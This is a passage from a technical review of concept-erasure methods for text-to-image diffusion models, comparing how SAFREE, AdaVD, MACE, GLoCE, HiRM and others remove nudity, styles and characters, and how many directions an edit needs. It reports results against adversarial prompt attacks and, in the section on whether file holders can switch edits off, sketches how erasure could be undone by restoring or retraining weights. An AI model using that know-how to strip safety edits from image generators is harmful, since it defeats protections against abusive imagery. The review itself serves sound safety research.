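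On P4D, a set of prompts optimized to make safety-tuned models produce nudity, this setting reduced the share of images with detected nudity from 72.8% to 5.4%. With SAFREE, which projects the embedding using a list of keywords, the share was 54.4%. The learned correction had an FID of 12.9 on everyday captions, so it didn't cause a general loss of image quality.

Sakurai and colleagues tried ranks from 1 to 333, as well as a correction with no low-rank factors. Low ranks consistently balanced detections and FID better than the unrestricted correction, and the researchers chose 32. They ran this experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the correction table has 77 rows and so can't have a rank above 77. They describe 333 as the maximum rank because it equals the sequence length, but the settings of 128, 256 and 333 add parameters without letting the method express any new corrections.

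Even a rank of 32 may be higher than the method needs. The researchers optimized the correction 20 times from different starting points for one prompt that asks for nudity, and computed the singular values of the result. With R = 32, one or two singular directions dominated, while the unrestricted correction had a much flatter spectrum. The low-rank correction also acted mainly on the prompt's own tokens, whereas the unrestricted one acted more evenly across all tokens, including padding.

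A low rank here means that all tokens move along the same few directions in embedding space, so the finding is compatible with a concept subspace of one or two dimensions. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single prompt, and the optimizer may account for part of the difference. AdamW scales each parameter's step separately, which can turn a gradient concentrated in a few directions into an update spread across many when nothing restricts the rank.

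A dominant direction is not necessarily the direction of nudity. Any change that lowers the detector's score reduces the loss, which has no term for staying close to the prompt. Sakurai and colleagues show failures in which the image turned into an abstract texture or an unrelated object. Establishing that the learned direction represents nudity would require comparing it with the directions that SVD finds, or applying it to other prompts to see whether it removes nudity there too.

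Training can also produce one correction for all prompts. The best-documented example is the matrix that Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, apply to the text encoder's output, though they put no limit on its rank. They collected unsafe phrases in seven categories, such as violence and self-harm, and had GPT-4 write a safe counterpart for each, for example "saved" for "killed". Gradient descent then minimizes

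‖e_safe − W e_unsafe‖²

When a user's prompt arrives, a small classifier looks for unsafe phrases, including ones like "screw you" whose individual words are harmless. The program replaces the embedding *e* of a flagged phrase with a mixture of *e* and W*e*. Without the classifier, this would be risky because the loss doesn't penalize W for changing harmless phrases. A single matrix handles every category, so an operator can't suppress violence while allowing nudity. A low-rank version would train W = I + BA, which starts close to the identity and can change the embedding only along a few directions.

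*Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) replaces fixed directions with a small transformer that reads the prompt's embedding and computes a harmful component for each token. The program then subtracts these components. The transformer can take context into account in a way that no single matrix can, but the method has no concept subspace to inspect or build into the weights.

Gradients can also yield directions for later use. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2026) uses SDXL to generate 10,000 images from one prompt, such as "a picture of an elf". It then takes pairs of these images, adds noise to the first and measures how far the network's estimate of the clean image is from the second. The gradient of this error with respect to the token's embedding shows how the embedding would have to change to turn the first image into the second. *ELROND* extracts the main directions from 10,000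 such gradients with principal component analysis (SVD after subtracting the average).

These gradients have no component along directions that don't affect the image network's output. SVD on prompts can select such directions, because a direction can vary a lot in the text encoder's output and barely affect the image. In a small artificial model with three to six known directions per shape, the gradient method recovered 94% to 97% of the true subspace, but about a quarter of the subspace it found for circles was outside the true one.

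Skierś and colleagues built the method to explore what a model can draw, and it would need to be adapted for erasure. It finds directions along which elves differ from one another, so deleting them would tend to make all elves look alike. Removing elves would require pairs that differ in whether an elf is present.

### Cost and blind spots

| Source | What it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (*CE-SDWV*) | A language model or a template; no pictures | 28 seconds per concept |
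| Images (Chen and colleagues) | At least one reference picture, plus prompt templates | One textual inversion per picture |
| Gradient descent (Sakurai and colleagues) | The concept's name and a detector | No preparation; 1.9 to 7.1 seconds per image for P4D prompts |

SAFER uses textual inversion, which requires training through the image network but leaves the weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe SAFER as needing no additional training. Working from pictures can be fast, since Fuchi and Takagi's method takes seven to eight seconds for a style. The per-image method takes just under two seconds on harmless prompts whatever the budget, although it still has to decode and check the emerging image at each step it searches. It starts afresh with every image and never produces a matrix that a developer could build into the weights, so anyone who runs an open model can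 leave it out.

Text-based directions can miss prompts such as "Starry Night", which doesn't contain Van Gogh's name. The image network may have learned to connect the title with his style from captioned pictures. If so, the prompt's vectors may barely extend along a direction learned from the words "Van Gogh", and projection would then leave them almost unchanged. A language model can add famous titles to the vocabulary, but the directions still depend on which titles it lists.

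Learning directions from pictures helps because pictures show the style whatever a prompt calls it. Chen and colleagues found no trace of Van Gogh's style in SAFER's images for "The Starry Night", the title that had got past earlier methods. Synonyms for objects, such as "jet" for "airplane", also rarely got past SAFER. However, the tests on painting titles are partly circular, because the direction that blocked "water lily" was learned from *Water Lilies*, and the iconic paintings added later may have included *Impression, Sunrise*. Testing titles of paintings kept out of the reference set would show whether the method had learned the style or only the paintings in the set.

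Methods that check the image as it forms are the least sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Sakurai and colleagues tested such a method on ten cartoon characters in Stable Diffusion 3.5, using prompts that named the character and prompts that only described it, such as a famous mouse from an old American animation. GPT-4o-mini recognised the character in 83.5% of the unedited model's images and in none of those made with the method's stronger setting. Artists' styles were harder to erase, with recognition falling from 57.8% to 9.6%.

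This approach is instead limited by its detector. CLIP can confuse a harmless picture with a forbidden one, and some unsafe content becomes visible only after the checks have ended. Targets can also interfere with each other. When Picasso was added to a list of nudity, Mickey Mouse and Elsa, FID rose from 12.8 to 27.2 and the share of P4D images with detected nudity rose from 24% to 34%.

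## Should the edit go in the embedding, the encoder or the attention layers?

Once developers have a concept's directions, they have to choose where in the model to remove them. They can filter each prompt's embedding, alter the text encoder, change the values inside the cross-attention layers, or edit the image network's features. The choice affects how long each image takes to generate, how well the edit preserves the rest of the picture, and whether someone who has the model files can disable the edit.

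### Why editing the concept's own word is not enough

Replacing the vector of the word that names a concept may not remove the concept from the image. *MACE* tests this with the prompt "puppy on the grass", replacing the vector at the position of "puppy" with that of the last end marker. Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy, because the encoder's self-attention, which passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, had left traces of "puppy" in the vectors of "grass" and the end markers.

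The replacement vector came from the end of the prompt, so it also contained information about the puppy. The test shows that the model can generate the puppy without the word's own vector, but it doesn't show which of the other vectors supplied the information.

In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) set groups of values to zero in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zeroing the values of the prompt's words removed Snoopy, while zeroing those of the end markers worked better for nudity. They conclude that a concept with a name is concentrated near that name, while a more diffuse concept builds up towards the end of the prompt.

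This is hard to reconcile with the puppy test, or with Kim and No's finding that memorized images still appear when the prompt's words are removed. The method may explain part of the difference. Zeroing a token's value leaves its key in place, so the token still receives its share of attention but contributes nothing. In the puppy test, an informative vector contributed instead.

The problem is worse in newer generators such as FLUX, which uses T5 as a text encoder alongside CLIP. In T5, each token's vector depends on both earlier and later tokens. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their test on FLUX, zeroing either group of vectors did not reliably remove the target.

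### Filtering the embedding at run time

SAFREE, the method by Yoon and colleagues, leaves all weights alone and tries to work out which tokens carry the concept. The operator supplies a list of keywords, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. P_C projects onto the subspace that their embeddings span. For each token *i* in the user's prompt, the program averages the embeddings of all the other tokens, p̄_i, and measures how far this average lies from the subspace:

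d_i = ‖(I − P_C) p̄_i‖

If leaving out a token moves the rest of the prompt away from the keywords, that token was pulling the prompt towards them. The program flags token *i* if d_i is more than 1% above the mean of the other distances (α = 0.01). For example, suppose four tokens have distances of 10, 10, 10 and 10.3. The limit for the last token is 10.1, so the program flags it. The limit for each of the others is about 10.2, so they pass.

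The rule compares each token only with the others in the same prompt, so it has no fixed standard for what is unsafe. It can flag a token in a harmless prompt, and it may flag none in a prompt whose tokens are all equally close to the keywords.

The program then applies the double projection described earlier, replacing each flagged embedding *p* with P_I(I − P_C)p, where P_I projects onto the span of the averages p̄_i. It leaves unflagged tokens unchanged.

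The program also varies the number of denoising steps that use the filtered embedding:

t' = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj)),  where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the whole prompt's embedding and p_proj is its projected version. The formula gives five steps at a cosine of 1, seven at 0 and nine at −1. That is a narrow range for what Yoon and colleagues present as a way to filter strongly only when necessary.

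The last component compares the broad, low-frequency image features that the original and filtered prompts produce, and weakens those that the filtered prompt has made stronger.

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE's components separately on P4D, the set of prompts optimized to produce nudity. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of prompts with the unedited model, 43.0% when the flagged tokens were replaced with an empty embedding, 41.7% when they were projected instead, and 38.4% with full SAFREE. On another attack set, MMA-Diffusion, the attack succeeded less often with the empty embedding (51.2%) than with full SAFREE (58.5%). So most of the protection seems to come from finding the right tokens. Projection's advantage over blanking them is a slightly better FID on everyday captions, 36.5 instead of 37.6.

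### Changing the text encoder

An edit inside the encoder can act before the concept has fully spread to other tokens. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) builds on earlier work that traced visual attributes such as style to the first block of CLIP's text encoder. In the paper's test, an existing method that edits one matrix in that block reduced the share of images with nudity from 24.8% to 7.1%.

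They then trained the first block to produce random vectors for the target. This reduced nudity to 0.75% but ruined other images, and the score for how well images matched everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. Their explanation is that the first block produces partial features that many concepts share, and later blocks combine these into complete meanings, so scrambling the shared features damages everything built from them.

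Their method, HiRM, changes the same block but sets its objective at the end of the encoder. For a prompt of T tokens that names the target, training minimizes

L = (1/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − c r_t‖²

where h_t is the last block's output for token *t*, r_t is a random vector of length one, and *c* sets the scale. The gradient passes back through the frozen later blocks, and only the first block's weights change. The first block no longer has to produce random features itself. It only has to change enough for the final output to lose the target.

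A second version replaces the random vectors with meaningful ones. For Van Gogh, it uses the encoder's output for "Painting". For nudity, it takes the output for "naked woman in the apartment" minus the output for "woman in the apartment", and subtracts this difference from the output for a nude prompt. The encoder thus learns to produce embeddings that already lack a concept direction. The weight update itself isn't low-rank, since training can change the whole first block.

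On MMA-Diffusion, the second version lowered the attack's success rate from 67.9% to 3.3%, while SAFREE lowered it to 30.3% in the same test. Their FIDs on everyday captions were almost identical. Lee, Kim and Hwang acknowledge that HiRM may also suppress harmless parts of a target prompt, because it steers every token in the same way.

A modified encoder can be swapped into any generator that uses CLIP, including FLUX. In FLUX, this reduced the success rate of a set of attack prompts called Ring-A-Bell from 88.4% to 37.9%. The same approach reduced it from 95.8% to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The drop was probably smaller in FLUX because FLUX still receives the concept through T5. Adding the modified encoder to EraseAnything, a method that fine-tunes FLUX's image network, reduced the success rate from 29.5% to 3.2%.

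MapRoute leaves the encoder frozen and places small modules, called mappers, after it. According to Diao (2026), in the Chinese news report *研究提出一种轻量级、语义感知的概念擦除框架*, each mapper goes through a self-supervised training stage and then an erasure stage. For each prompt, MapRoute computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and each target's embedding, then applies the mappers for the K most similar targets one after another.

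Activating only the mappers for the K targets most similar to the prompt keeps the number of active mappers small, even if the list of targets is long. But some K targets will always be the most similar, so without an additional cutoff a harmless prompt would also pass through K mappers, and preserving its output would depend on how little they change it. An indirect prompt such as "Starry Night" may also fail to activate the right mapper.

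### Changing the values in cross-attention

AdaVD, by Wang and colleagues, edits only the token values, since these largely determine what appears in the picture. This is close to projecting the embedding, but there is a difference. Let *c* be the target's embedding and W one layer's value matrix. Projecting *c* out of a token's embedding *e* changes the token's value to

We − [(c·e)/(c·c)] Wc

AdaVD instead computes the target's value, Wc, and projects that out:

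We − [(Wc·We)/(Wc·Wc)] Wc

Both formulas subtract a multiple of Wc, but the amount depends on the overlap between embeddings in the first formula and between values in the second. These overlaps can differ because multiplying by W can change the angle between two vectors. For example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), with c = (1, 0) and e = (0, 1). The embeddings are perpendicular, so the first formula subtracts nothing. Their values, (1, 0) and (1, 1), overlap, so the second formula changes e's value from (1, 1) to (0, 1).

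AdaVD can therefore remove traces of the target that only appear after multiplication by W. It can also damage a harmless word that W happens to bring close to the target. To limit this, AdaVD multiplies the amount it subtracts by

δ = s / (1 + exp(−p(cos(Wc, We) − ε)))

where *s* sets the maximum strength, ε the cosine at which δ reaches half of it, and *p* how sharply it rises.

Wang and colleagues compared AdaVD with MACE by erasing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For Snoopy prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 28.5 to 20.3 with AdaVD and to 20.8 with MACE. Pictures of SpongeBob changed far less with AdaVD, with an FID of 8.6 relative to the unedited model's pictures, compared with 111.9 for MACE.

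*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that most erasure methods were built for generators like Stable Diffusion 1.4. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text and image tokens enter the same attention layers, and both have keys and values. Zhou and colleagues tried erasing Snoopy from different parts of these layers in FLUX. Lower is better in every column of the table.

| What the edit changes | Snoopy: CLIP score | Dog: FID | Cat: FID |
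|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.08 | – | – |
| Text keys | 27.14 | 23.48 | 26.69 |
| Text values | 20.10 | 9.25 | 16.43 |
| Text keys and values | 19.95 | 78.22 | 88.35 |
| Image keys | 24.02 | 29.35 | 46.92 |
| Image values | 23.92 | 161.63 | 203.95 |

Editing the text values is the best choice here. Editing the text keys as well barely improved the erasure and did much more damage to images of dogs and cats. Editing the image values often ruined the image.

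Uni-AdaVD also adapts the target vector to the encoder. For a named concept in CLIP, it uses the vector for the last word of the name, as AdaVD does. For a diffuse concept such as nudity, it averages the vectors from that word to the end marker, and for T5 it averages the vectors of all the real tokens. It also gives each layer its own threshold ε. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all layers, the CLIP score for Snoopy on FLUX was 25.0 instead of 20.1, and the FID for dogs was 34.6 instead of 9.3.

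These changes reduced the number of nudity detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 26, compared with 95 for AdaVD and 406 for the unedited model. They also led to a higher FID on everyday captions, 17.2 instead of 11.1. They were less effective on FLUX, where 146 of 460 detections remained.

Uni-AdaVD edits only the first six of 30 denoising steps. In the FLUX test, this was enough to remove Snoopy, while starting after the sixth step often failed. *MACE* instead concentrates its training on later, less noisy steps. It argues that the early steps of a portrait produce a vague face that could still become anyone, so changing them to erase Paul Walker could also affect Paul Wesley. The best timing may depend on the concept, because a cartoon dog's shape probably forms earlier than the details that distinguish two men's faces. However, the two papers also used different generators, which could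 explain the difference.

### Working on image features or weights

A change to a token's value can affect every location that attends to the token. GLoCE, from Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, acts on the features of each location separately. The researchers first generate a few images of the target and of an anchor, such as "a person" for George Clooney, and use SVD to find the main directions of the features in each set. The module then replaces the feature vector X at a location with

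X' = (1 − s)X + s[ημ_a + P(X − μ_c)],  where P = ηV_aV_aᵀ(I − V_cV_cᵀ)

Here μ_c and μ_a are the average features of the target and the anchor, the columns of V_c and V_a are their main directions, and η sets the strength. For celebrities, P deletes 16 target directions and keeps only the component along two anchor directions. So where the gate *s* is close to one, the feature becomes the anchor's average plus a little variation.

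The gate uses a single direction *v*, which separates the target from celebrities in general:

s = sigmoid(α[(v·(X − β))² − γ])

β is the average feature for "a celebrity". The researchers set γ using similar people who should stay, so that the gate rarely opens for them. A location showing Morgan Freeman should therefore keep its features while one showing George Clooney loses them.

Lee, Lim and Chun tested this by erasing 50 people from the model, then using prompts that named an erased celebrity and a retained one together. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector recognised each celebrity.

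| Method | Erased celebrity | Retained celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.0 | 20.7 |
| MACE | 9.5 | 81.8 |
| GLoCE | 1.2 | 95.2 |
| GLoCE without the gate | 0.7 | 74.8 |

This is the most direct evidence on precision within one picture, and it strongly favours GLoCE. Some of the damage from the other methods may come from leakage between tokens, since the second name's vector also carries information about the first person. Most of GLoCE's advantage comes from the gate. Among the other parts, the constant term that shifts features towards the anchor's average mattered most for erasure. Without it, the detector recognised the erased celebrity in 6.7% of images instead of 1.2%.

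*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reports that GLoCE still degrades concepts close to the target. GLoCE's success seems to conflict with the damage from editing image values in FLUX, but the two edits differ a lot. GLoCE learns its directions from image features and uses a gate, whereas the FLUX edit uses AdaVD's method, which starts from the target's text.

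MACE puts its edits into the key and value matrices. After a closed-form step that removes traces of the target from neighbouring words, it trains a separate LoRA for each target. For this it generates eight images of the target, and a segmentation model marks where the target appears in each. Training then minimizes

Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the map of attention to one of the target's tokens, M is the mask of the marked area, and ⊙ multiplies them location by location. The LoRA thus learns to stop the target's words from drawing attention where the target would appear.

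Adding many LoRAs together makes them interfere with one another. MACE instead solves for one matrix, which adds no extra parts to the finished model. For each LoRA's target, this matrix gives nearly the same output as that LoRA, and it barely changes the output for other embeddings.

SPM, the method in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), keeps its small trained modules, called adapters, separate. Each adapter has an inner dimension of one, and users can combine several or move them to another compatible model without retraining. SPM also adjusts each adapter's strength to the prompt, so an adapter that erases Snoopy has little effect on a prompt about a legislator.

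### What each place costs

In Yoon and colleagues' test, SAFREE took 9.85 seconds per image and UCE took 6.78. Wang and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds for AdaVD, 1.7 for SPM and 0.9 for MACE. The two tests used different graphics cards and numbers of steps, so the timings are comparable only within each test.

Preparing to erase ten concepts took four seconds with AdaVD and 535 with MACE. MACE then generates each image 0.9 seconds faster, so it makes up the difference after about 590 images. AdaVD therefore suits a list of targets that changes often, while MACE suits a busy service whose list is stable.

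| Method | Place of the edit | Extra time per image | How someone with the files can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Prompt embedding | About 45% more than UCE | Skip the filter |
| HiRM | Text encoder | None | Load the original CLIP encoder |
| AdaVD | Cross-attention values | Twice MACE's total | Skip the projection |
| GLoCE | Image features | Some, for the added modules | Remove the modules |
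| MACE | Key and value matrices | None | Restore the original matrices |

### Can someone who holds the files switch the edit off?

SAFREE and AdaVD are extra steps in the program, so anyone with the source code can skip them, as users could with the output filter in the first Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues merge SAFER's projection into the cross-attention weights and claim that this makes the projection difficult to bypass, even for users with full access to the parameters.

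The claim doesn't hold for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in the tests. Its original weights are public, so a user can copy the original key and value matrices back into the edited model or download the original model. HiRM has the same problem. Its edited encoder is a separate file, which makes it easy to transfer to other models, but anyone can replace that file with the public CLIP encoder.

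The claim is stronger if a developer releases only the edited version of a new model. Projecting out a direction *u* gives W' = W − (Wu)uᵀ, which contains no information about Wu, so no calculation on W' alone can recover the original. But it may still be possible to identify *u* from W'. In the widest layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the matrices have 1,280 rows and 768 columns. If W originally had no null direction, *u* is now the only direction that W' maps to zero, and standard linear algebra will find it.

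A user could then train a replacement for Wu in each matrix. Across all the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4, this means training about 25,000 numbers per deleted direction, out of roughly 860 million in the image network. The edit leaves the other weights in place, including those that turn the values into a picture. Training so few numbers on some example images should take little compute, but how well it would restore the concept would have to be tested.

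A softened projection is even easier to undo. If it leaves a tenth of the component along *u*, multiplying that component by ten restores the original matrix, apart from rounding errors. Merging an edit into the weights therefore stops users who can only delete a line of code, but probably not those who can fine-tune a model.

Users of an online service can't access the model files, so the operator can choose a method on cost and precision alone. Lee, Kim and Hwang intend HiRM for deployments that a provider or platform controls. CivitAI, a platform for sharing image models, uses SPM to keep child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content out of its on-site generator. It trains adapters for different concepts and merges them into one, as users do with LoRAs.

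## How many directions does one concept need?

The main setting in low-rank erasure is the rank, the number of directions an edit deletes. If the rank is too low, part of the concept remains and a paraphrased prompt can still produce it, while too high a rank also deletes meaning that the target shares with other concepts.

Deleting five random directions out of 768 would remove an average of 0.65% (5/768) of a vector's squared length. But concept directions aren't random, and prompts use some directions much more than others. Deleting one that many prompts use, such as a direction for the presence of a person, does far more damage than deleting a random one.

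### Choosing the rank from singular values

Suppose that SVD on a table of prompts about one concept gives the singular values 6, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 50, and each direction's share of that total is the share of variance it explains. (If the researcher hasn't subtracted the average embedding, it is strictly a share of squared length.)

| Direction | Singular value | Square | Variance explained | Running total | Removed by soft weighting |
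|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 72% | 72% | 96% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 18% | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8% | 98% | 47% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 100% | 17% |

The simplest rule is to fix the rank in advance, as Chen and colleagues do by keeping only the first direction for each reference image. Another is to add directions until the running total reaches a threshold. Moon and colleagues use 95%, which would give a rank of 3 here, while a threshold of 90% would give 2.

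The same numbers measure how much the subspace misses. *CleanVideo* (2026), which erases concepts from video generators, gives the average squared distance between the examples and the subspace as the sum of the leftover squares divided by the number of examples. With a rank of 2 and ten prompts, that is (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. The paper also derives an upper limit on the rank, equal to twice the product of the number of attention heads, the head size and the number of layers. The number of heads times the head size is usually the full width of a layer, so this limit exceeds the number of coordinates available. It therefore can't establish that the rank is low, and researchers still have to measure the spectrum.

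Spectral weighting replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. CURE, the softened projection from earlier, gives each direction a weight that rises with its singular value and then levels off. One function with this shape is

w = αp / ((α − 1)p + 1)

where p is the share of variance explained. Setting α to 10 gives the last column of the table. Weak directions are more likely to be noise, so it makes sense to delete less of them. However, this also leaves almost a third of the second direction in place, and such leftovers may be one reason why CURE erased so weakly in Moon and colleagues' tests.

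The number of concept directions that an explained-variance threshold keeps also depends on what else the prompts have in common. Suppose all the prompts share an offset with a singular value of 20, at right angles to the concept's four directions. The squared singular values now add up to 450. The offset and the concept's first direction together explain 97% of this total, so the 95% rule keeps only those two and leaves out the concept's second and third directions, which it included before.

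Similar thresholds on the retain set determine which directions an edit may use. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies an eigenvalue limit of the kind described earlier, but sets it separately for each layer. Wei, Li and colleagues expect some layers to handle textures and edges that many concepts share, and others to handle meanings specific to one concept. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same text embedding, so the permitted space varies between layers only because the limits differ.

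*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) further trains an already edited model to make the erased concept harder to revive, while protecting the leading directions of the retained concepts' activations. Covering 90% to 95% of the variance in those activations, as is usual for image classifiers, protected too many directions. The best range was 50% to 70% for styles and 70% to 90% for objects, so the right percentage may depend on the kind of model and target.

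### Variance in the prompts and effect on the image

Explained variance measures how much the prompts differ along a direction, which can be very different from how much that direction affects the image. Suppose that moving one unit along each of the four directions in the table changes the image by 0.1, 1, 3 and 0.5 units, respectively. Multiplying by the singular values gives effects of 0.6, 3, 6 and 0.5. The third direction has the largest effect but explains only 8% of the variance, so erasing just enough of the top directions to explain 90% would leave it in place. Erasing the first direction, which explains 72%, would barely change the image.

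High explained variance does not guarantee that directions will generalise to new prompts. In Moon and colleagues' recognition test, described earlier, the directions from text embeddings and those from cross-attention outputs both explained at least 95% of the variance in their own data, but the text directions generalised much worse.

Deleting a direction and looking at the images is more informative, as is searching the edited model for anything that still produces the target. *SuMa* describes a small experiment of the second kind. After the researchers used Kumari and colleagues' method to erase a concept by targeting one token, textual inversion found a pseudo-word within 300 training steps that still produced the concept.

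Saha and colleagues build such a search into their method, PARSE, and use the results to decide the rank. PARSE first measures how each token in the text encoder's vocabulary changes the network's noise estimate. Tokens that change it in much the same way as the target become candidates for erasure, and CLIP checks whether images made from those tokens show the target. The values of the tokens that pass span the first erase subspace, with orthonormal basis E. The remaining tokens supply a retain subspace, with orthonormal basis R, and PARSE makes E perpendicular to R.

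Textual inversion then looks for a pseudo-word that brings the target back in the edited model. If *v* is that pseudo-word's value, scaled to length one, the part that neither subspace covers is

r = (I − RRᵀ)(I − EEᵀ)v

PARSE adds the direction of *r* to the erase subspace only if the length of *r* exceeds 0.6, which means that *v* is at an angle of more than 37 degrees to the space that E and R span together. A pseudo-word that mostly overlaps with retained concepts therefore adds no direction. The search stops after at most five rounds.

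The retain bank holds about 40,000 tokens, far more than the number of coordinates in a layer's values. The span of all the tokens would probably leave no direction to erase, so R must be a much smaller summary of the bank.

Saha and colleagues tested the method with and without this expansion. For nudity, expansion reduced the success rate of an attack that learns pseudo-words from 24.0% to 3.4%. The reduction was smaller for Van Gogh (10.0% to 6.0%) and garbage trucks (13.0% to 8.6%), as one would expect if nudity needs more directions. Some improvement was likely because the attack resembles the search that PARSE uses to find its directions. But for nudity, expansion also reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell, which uses adversarial text prompts instead, from 20.0% to 2.7%.

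The extra directions did little damage to other images. FID on everyday captions improved from 14.7 to 14.2 for nudity and hardly changed for the other two targets. When the researchers kept the expansion but stopped protecting the retain subspace, FID for nudity was 15.2. Changing the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 made almost no difference, perhaps because the pseudo-words that matter lie almost entirely outside the existing subspace.

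### A character, a style and nudity

A cartoon character has a name and a fairly constant appearance, so one direction may be enough to stop prompts that use the name. A painter's style can vary between periods. When Chen and colleagues used a single painting to erase Monet's style, traces of it remained, and they needed several paintings to remove them. Nudity has no single name or appearance, and prompts can imply it through clothing, poses or artistic genres.

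Moon and colleagues' results broadly fit this order. They compared AdaVD, which removes one direction at each token position, with their own method, CASE, which removes several. For styles, characters and celebrities, CASE runs each of six prompts from ten noise patterns for ten denoising steps, which gives 600 vectors of cross-attention output per layer. For nudity it uses 50 prompts. It then applies the 95% rule. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the target, for ordinary prompts and for Ring-A-Bell's attack prompts.

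| Target | Ordinary: unedited | Ordinary: AdaVD | Ordinary: CASE | Attack: unedited | Attack: AdaVD | Attack: CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 68.5 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 4.4 |
| Characters | 85.5 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 11.4 |
| Artists' styles | 65.5 | 34.7 | 20.7 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 17.4 |
| Nudity | 37.7 | 38.2 | 1.6 | 73.1 | 70.1 | 2.7 |

One direction was enough to erase celebrities and characters in ordinary prompts, where AdaVD beat CASE. But AdaVD removed only about half of the style detections and had no effect on nudity. Under attack, it did badly even on celebrities, so erasing the name had left other ways to generate the face.

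The number of directions can't explain all of this. CASE also learns from a different part of the model, and AdaVD weakens its edit for tokens that don't resemble the target. Uni-AdaVD sharply reduced nudity detections while still using a single target vector per layer, so choosing a better direction can help as much as adding more. AdaVD's nudity score also varies greatly between studies. Saha and colleagues found nudity in 2.1% of AdaVD's images for direct prompts, compared with 65.2% for the unedited model.

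*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* makes the most detailed case that broad concepts have no single direction. Its example is violence, which includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots. In the paper's sample images, SAFREE removed the bloodshed but left other forms of violence.

For example, suppose the three forms point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average direction is (1, 1, 1)/√3, and deleting it leaves each form with 82% of its length. One direction would work only if the three forms shared a large common component.

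For each broad concept, the researchers wrote 400 prompts, paired each with a matching prompt that left the concept out, and generated four images from every prompt. CLIP's image encoder turned the images into vectors. For each pair of prompts, the researchers subtracted each of the four vectors without the concept from each of the four with it, which gave 16 differences per pair and 6,400 in total. They then grouped the differences using k-means, a clustering algorithm, and averaged each group to get a *concept prototype*.

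These prototypes come from image embeddings, but the generator needs text embeddings. The method therefore trains a short sequence of artificial token vectors for each prototype until CLIP's text encoder turns the sequence into a vector that points the same way as the prototype. When a user's prompt arrives, the program picks the most similar prototype, provided the similarity exceeds a threshold, and steers away from it:

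noise = n_empty + s(n_prompt − n_empty) − β(n_prototype − n_empty)

The researchers used 16 prototypes for each broad concept, two for a character and one for a style. To choose the number, they tried values from 1 to 128. Detections of sexual content fell as the number rose to 16, but the images also matched their prompts less closely. Above 16, much of that match returned and the erasure remained competitive.

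This pattern doesn't mean that sexual content has a rank of 16, because the 16 prototypes could all lie in a plane and span only two dimensions. The program also steers away from just one prototype per prompt, so a longer list doesn't remove more meaning from each image. It makes each prototype more specific, which may be why the match recovered.

The researchers also looked up the vocabulary words closest to each prototype, which show what a larger set picks up. Of the 16 prototypes for sexual content, four correspond to explicit nudity and three to lingerie or swimwear. Another is closest to "hikers" and "bearded", one to first names such as "kaitlyn" and "paige", and one has no clear meaning. The prototypes for violence include one for stadiums and cheerleaders and another for bartenders and waitresses. Projecting out all these directions at once could damage many harmless prompts. Using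 them one at a time limits the damage, although prompts about hikers might still trigger one by mistake.

On a benchmark of inappropriate prompts, a detector flagged 5.2% of the method's images, compared with 8.8% for SAFREE, 10.0% for AdaVD and 35.6% for the unedited model. On P4D, the attack succeeded on 14.5% of prompts, compared with 38.0% for SAFREE, but FID was worse (45.1 instead of 36.3). In a test that erased three painters' styles, using one prototype per style changed the target images less than SAFREE or AdaVD did and disturbed other images much less. These results may reflect the strength of the steering as well as the number of prototypes.

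### What "rank" means in a video model and a LoRA

Some published ranks don't count the directions that an edit deletes. Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* that erasing a concept from Open-Sora, an open video generator, requires only 0.8% of the original space, or 100 directions. This implies a space of about 12,500 coordinates.

Their method starts with five pairs of inputs, each consisting of text and an image, that differ only in whether the concept is present. Averaging the differences in the model's internal activations gives a "refusal vector". To clean it of unrelated content, the researchers compute

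C = C_concept − αC_neutral

where C_concept is the covariance of the differences and C_neutral that of activations from neutral prompts. They keep the k leading directions of C and project the refusal vector onto them. The edit then deletes the single direction that results:

W' = W(I − λuuᵀ)

Here *u* is the cleaned refusal vector, scaled to length one, and λ sets the strength of the change to W. This change has rank one for any k, so the 100 directions are a filter for finding *u*.

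Erasure worked best with k = 100 directions. Facchiano and colleagues suggest that a larger k includes unrelated content and a smaller k misses part of the concept. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the use of five pairs of inputs. If each pair supplies one difference per layer, as in the paper's formulas, the five differences span at most four dimensions once their average is subtracted, so most of the 100 directions must come from the neutral prompts or be arbitrary.

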